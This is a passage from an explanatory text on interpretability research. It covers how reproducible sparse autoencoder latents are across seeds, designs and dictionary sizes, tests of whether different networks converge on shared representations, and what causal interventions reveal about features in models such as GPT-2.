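*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured this likelihood with 96 TopK SAEs of 16,384 latents each, trained on a layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and 10% in at most 5%. The overall overlap was higher than for Pythia, but the two experiments used different networks and dictionary sizes. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs overlap more when they have smaller dictionaries, fewer active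 latents or longer training, so no single percentage describes SAEs in general.

A latent can have a good description and still have no close match in another SAE. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's first SAE was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting the latent's activity. In the second SAE, the closest available partner had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the network has no feature for such citations.

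The latents that rarely returned in GPT-2 tended to respond to the spelling of words rather than their meaning. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the latents that nearly always returned. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those latents returned reliably, though many had descriptions that scored well, so reproducibility distinguished the trained network from the random one but description scores did not.

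### The same region with different directions

An SAE that fails to reproduce a latent may still represent the same information with other latents. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by planting 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was much easier to recover than the directions within it, because many sets of directions in a plane can rebuild nearly the same points.

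Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell, from a latent's direction alone, whether the latent was one that rarely returns. The classifier worked almost as well on an SAE with another seed as on the SAE it was trained on. The unreliable latents of different SAEs therefore lie in similar parts of the activation space, although their individual directions do not match. These latents still span many dimensions, with an effective number about 60% of the total, compared with 80% for the reliable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also note that this kind of ambiguity may not explain every latent that fails to return.

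Matching latents by direction can also exaggerate agreement between seeds. Two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. If six latents divide a circle of hues, for example, another seed could rotate them all by 30 degrees, which would move every border. Each latent would still have a partner with a similarity of 0.87, so all six would count as shared. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a similarity of 0.7 is far too high to be a coincidence. It is evidence that two latents are related, but they may still pick out different categories.

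### Why a more consistent method may only be more biased

Some SAE designs give more consistent results than others. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, including these three with similar numbers of active latents:

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Return in at least 95% of runs | Return in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
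| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The most consistent design is also the least accurate at reconstruction, though this need not always be so. Consistency is easy to get if accuracy doesn't matter, because a strong bias reduces the variation between runs whether or not the bias is correct. An algorithm that ignored the activations and always returned the same list of directions would be perfectly consistent. So would k-means if it always started from the guess that gave the worse split of the rectangle.

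Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed a design that ties the dictionary to the data. An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere. In an archetypal SAE, each direction is a weighted average of points in the activation space,

dᵢ = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. There are too many activations to use them all, so Fel and colleagues first ran k-means and used 32,000 cluster centres as the points c₁ to cₙ. A relaxed version lets each direction depart from such an average by a limited amount.

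Fel and colleagues measured consistency by pairing the latents of two SAEs and averaging the cosine similarities. On the image network DINOv2, the average was 0.54 for TopK and 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, and both explained about 89% of the variance. The researchers take a value near 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts reappear with a new seed, but the average would also be near 0.5 if every latent had rotated by about 60 degrees.

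Part of the improvement may come from runs starting with the same dictionary. In the published pseudocode, the dictionary begins as a list of the k-means centres, in order, so two runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary even when their seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with a widely used collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind started all of them from one seed, which may partly explain close matches between SAEs for neighbouring layers.

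The restriction to averages can also be wrong for some features, and different seeds can then agree on the same mistake. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "spaniel" as perpendicular directions, so that an ordinary dog has the activation (1, 0) and a spaniel has (1, 1). Every weighted average of these points has a first coordinate of 1, so the dictionary can contain "dog" and a mixture of "dog" and "spaniel", but never "spaniel" alone. Every seed would produce absorption, and the perfect agreement between runs would make the mixture look like a real unit of the network. Fel and colleagues weaken this particular restriction by shifting each dimension to an average of zero before training.

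Fel and colleagues therefore tested accuracy separately. They made pictures by combining four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, passed them through image networks, and checked whether each object had a latent that signalled its presence. The archetypal SAEs averaged between 94% and 96% accuracy, depending on the network, and the ordinary ones averaged between 80% and 83%. For comparison, a latent that is never active would score 80% with 20 objects, because each object is missing from 80% of the pictures, and 56% with 9 objects. The archetypal SAEs still did much better than the ordinary ones, so the additional bias helped in this test. It is uncertain how often it helps with concepts that do not occur as separate objects.

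Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used those that recurred most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. This method removes latents that depend on one seed, but not mistakes that every seed repeats, such as absorption, which training encourages equally whatever the seed.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

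Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training, so latents that reflect the network should not depend too much on it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define a canonical set of units as unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into simpler ones).

One test of completeness moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. An added latent should improve the reconstruction if it carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and worsen it if the smaller SAE already has that information, because the reconstruction then contains the same component twice. Latents with no close match in the smaller SAE mostly improved the reconstruction, which shows that smaller SAEs are incomplete. The SAE with 1,536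 latents had 657 without a close match in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".

These SAEs also started from different random weights, so some of the 657 unmatched latents might have appeared in a small SAE with another seed. But Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which SAEs of this type on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents across seeds, so the seed is unlikely to explain why 43% of the larger dictionary had no match.

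A larger dictionary can also contain less basic units. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any combination, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can instead use one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although the six are simpler and better reflect how the network is organised.

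Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in a large SAE's dictionary. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs with small dictionaries.

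This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs are not atomic, but it doesn't show that their parts are atomic. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. It also favors sparse sums, as the first does, so it too could combine or divide whatever units the network has. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one for the task at hand, which is reasonable when the aim is to classify text or change a model's output. The number of categories then depends partly on the researcher's choice.

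### Whether different networks converge

If many different networks represent the same things as similar, the similarity may come from the world rather than from any one learner. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) observe that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more alike. A picture of a scene and a sentence about it are different views of the same world, and the researchers conjecture that networks trained on either will converge to a shared statistical model of that world. They call this shared model Platonic after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

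One of their measures uses 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture-caption pair, it finds the 10 other pictures that the vision model places nearest to the picture and the 10 other captions that the language model places nearest to the caption, then counts how many of those pictures have their captions among those 10. If three do, the pair scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all pairs, and unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023). Since nobody knows which layers correspond, the researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score.

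*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that this procedure and others like it can produce apparent convergence by themselves. Taking the highest of many scores favours deep models, because they have more layers to compare. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons. If two unrelated layers have a 1% chance of exceeding some high score, at least one of 144 independent comparisons will exceed it 76% of the time. Real comparisons aren't independent, because neighbouring layers are similar, so the effect is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

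Width has an even larger effect on some measures. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, measures how similar every pair of inputs is within each model, then compares the two sets of similarities. In a space with many more dimensions than inputs, random vectors are almost all perpendicular to each other, so any two random models will have similar sets. For two independent sets of n Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, the simplest version of CKA is about d/(n + d). Over the range of widths that Gröger and colleagues studied, from about 0.19n to 8n, this chance score rises from 0.16 to 0.89.

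Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture has the wrong one, and to repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. If τ is a score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if τ is 0.4, and 0.49 if τ is 0.02.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability, which fits the hypothesis. Afterwards, the correlation fell to 0.45, and CKA no longer increased systematically with model size. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The representations of more capable models are therefore more similar in which items are close together, but there is little evidence that they are similar in the distances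 between items.

Two networks can give every item the same nearest neighbour and still lead to different categories. Suppose one network places six items at 0, 1, 3, 4, 10 and 11 along a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 7, 8, 10 and 11. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but k-means with two clusters groups the first four items together in the first network and the last four together in the second.

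*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that these measures differ in two ways. The ones that lost their trend cover all the items and compare amounts of similarity, while the ones that kept it cover only nearby items and compare who the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues tried a version of CKA that concentrates on short distances, and it showed no alignment after correction. This suggests that it matters whether a measure compares neighbours or distances, not only whether it covers nearby items or all of them.

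### What networks may share besides the world

Two networks with similar architectures may resemble each other even before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. It concludes that much of the similarity comes from architecture and that training makes the models less alike.

The comparison shows that a high score can occur without learning. But we can't subtract 0.864 from 0.612 to find the contribution of training, and the remaining 0.612 need not come from the architecture, because training could have replaced one kind of similarity with another. In random models, inputs may be similar because they contain the same tokens, while trained models may group sentences that mean the same thing. CKA's single score doesn't distinguish between these kinds of agreement. Width can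 also distort the comparison unless the researchers correct for it.

Shared data are harder to rule out, because networks trained on different files can still inherit the same human choices about what to record. People photograph and write about the fish they catch, so a vision model and a language model may both associate fish with anglers, though most fish never encounter one. Their agreement would be evidence of a regularity in the data rather than a bias of one learner, but the regularity would be in what people record. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes the claim that networks converge on reality from the more modest claim that they converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. The modest claim is enough to support a role for data structure, and it allows for people's recording choices to shape that structure.

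How closely representations align also depends on the items used in the test. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, a representation is the joint product of a trained network and its input data, so the networks alone cannot fully explain why representations align. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much vision models differ in their representation of each picture. Selecting pictures by this measure raises or lowers the alignment between vision models and language models, even though the models stay the same.

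Two transformers trained on similar web pages could find similar features because of the data or because of their shared architecture. To separate these explanations, we would need networks that share as little as possible. If networks with very different architectures find similar features after training on the same data, architecture is a less likely explanation. If the similarity also disappears when the data change, that is much stronger evidence that the features reflect the data.

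### Changing the data at different stages

The simplest change is to examine the same trained network with different text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT, an early language model from Google. They chose a neuron in the last layer and collected the sentences that activated it most. Neuron 221 appeared to encode song titles in one dataset, but in others the sentences that activated it most had different patterns. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts that such a neuron seems to encode in different datasets as entirely unrelated, and reports the conclusion that none of them captures what the neuron encodes.

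For example, suppose a neuron's activity is a + b, where a is high for song titles and b is high for lists of dates. In a dataset where a ranges from 0 to 5 and b from 0 to 1, the sentences that activate the neuron most will all be song titles. In a dataset with the ranges reversed, they will all be lists of dates. The neuron computes the same sum in both cases, so the choice of dataset determines which of the two it appears to detect. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets for this reason. The same precaution makes sense for SAE latents, because researchers usually describe them from the passages where they are most active.

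Changing an SAE's training data may change which latents it learns, even though the network stays the same. For instance, SAEs trained on chat text had latents for refusal that SAEs trained on web text mostly lacked. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data instead. They used four SAE designs on three language models and compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million.

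By many of the usual measures, 5 million tokens were nearly enough. Reconstruction was only slightly worse than with 500 million, and probing for concepts with a single latent worked about as well. But for one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents at 5 million tokens strictly matched a latent in the reference, compared with 29% at 50 million.

The 29% is hard to interpret without knowing how well two full-sized runs would match. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, SAEs trained on exactly the same data shared only 30% or 42% of their latents. Those experiments used other networks and another design, but they suggest that 29% might already be close to the most we could expect. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on smaller samples will eventually agree with those trained on everything, but only if training finds the best dictionary and the best dictionary is unique. More data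 therefore reduces the errors that come from a small sample but doesn't remove ambiguity. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, about 8% of latents still hardly ever reappeared after 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh and colleagues also changed which activations the SAE received. Instead of choosing at random, one method repeatedly picked the activation farthest from those it had already picked. Descriptions of the resulting latents scored higher in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. Random selection preserves how often each kind of activation occurs, while this method gives unusual activations more weight. Its latents may be easier to describe, but they reflect frequencies that the researchers created.

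Neither change can show why the network has a feature. To learn that, we have to change the correlations in the network's own training data, as Karkada and colleagues did for word embeddings and de Vries and colleagues did for an image network. For a language model, this would mean training it twice, on texts that differ in one correlation, and searching both networks with the same method.

Each network has its own coordinates, so cosine similarity between dictionaries from different networks would not be a useful test. Researchers would have to compare when latents are active on the same passages. They would also need to train several networks on each text from different seeds, to measure how much latents vary when the correlations in the text have not changed.

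### Changing the data and the learner together

Changing one thing at a time can still mislead, because the effect of one change may depend on the other. A crossed design avoids this by training every learner on every dataset. Suppose we train two networks, A and B, on two datasets and measure where each puts the border between green and blue on a scale of hues. Here are two invented outcomes, with the same results for A in both:

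| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 60 | 80 |
| Learner B, first outcome | 62 | 82 |
| Learner B, second outcome | 60 | 60 |

In the first outcome, changing the dataset moves the border by 20 for both learners, while changing the learner moves it by only 2 on either dataset. The border therefore depends almost entirely on the data. The shift of 2 may just be variation between seeds, which we could check by running each of the four combinations with several seeds.

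In the second outcome, changing the dataset moves the border by 20 for learner A and not at all for learner B. Changing the learner makes no difference on dataset 1 and a difference of 20 on dataset 2. An experimenter who studied only B would conclude that the data are irrelevant, and one who used only dataset 1 would conclude that the learner is irrelevant. The border is at 80 only when learner A is combined with dataset 2, so the extra 20 can't be divided into a part due to the learner and a part due to the data.

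One can still calculate percentages. The usual method, analysis of variance, divides the variation between a set of results into parts for the data, the learner and their combination. With equal numbers of A and B, each part accounts for a third of the variation. But if 90% of the networks are like A, the data account for 82%, and if 10% are like A, they account for 5%. Each learner behaves the same way in all three cases, and only the proportions of the two learners change. The biologist Richard Lewontin likewise argued in 1974 that the percentages assigned to heredity and environment describe a particular population in particular surroundings, and do not measure how strongly each cause acts in general.

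In their colour experiments, De Vries and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects in pictures with ordinary hues, scenes in pictures with ordinary hues, and objects in pictures with shifted hues. They didn't train a network to recognise scenes in pictures with shifted hues, so we can't tell whether shifting the hues has the same effect on both tasks.

### What causal interventions add

Researchers can also change a latent inside a trained network and see how the output changes. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, left out some of the latents, and measured how much worse the network predicted the next token. Leaving out latents that nearly always return when the search is repeated worsened predictions much more than leaving out four times as many that rarely return. The larger group was active about 1.6 times as often in total, so rare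 activity alone doesn't explain its smaller effect.

A result like this is evidence that later layers use what the removed latents represent, which neither a good description nor agreement between seeds can establish. But the intervention acts on directions, and the researcher's name for a latent may not describe everything its direction represents. If a "spaniel" latent also contains "dog", removing it can change the network's answers about dogs in general. Strong interventions can also mislead, because setting a latent far above its natural range may change the output even if the latent has little influence in ordinary use.

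An effect on the output also doesn't mean that the network learned the direction. Changing an activation usually changes the output even in a network with random weights, because the later layers still use it.

Showing that a network uses a feature also doesn't explain where the feature came from. Suppose an image network has a latent for fingers, and removing it makes the network worse at recognising fish. This shows that the network uses fingers to identify fish. We would have to retrain it on pictures of fish without anglers to find out whether it does so because of the photographs. We could test whether the architecture contributes by training a different kind of network on the original pictures and checking whether it also relies on fingers.
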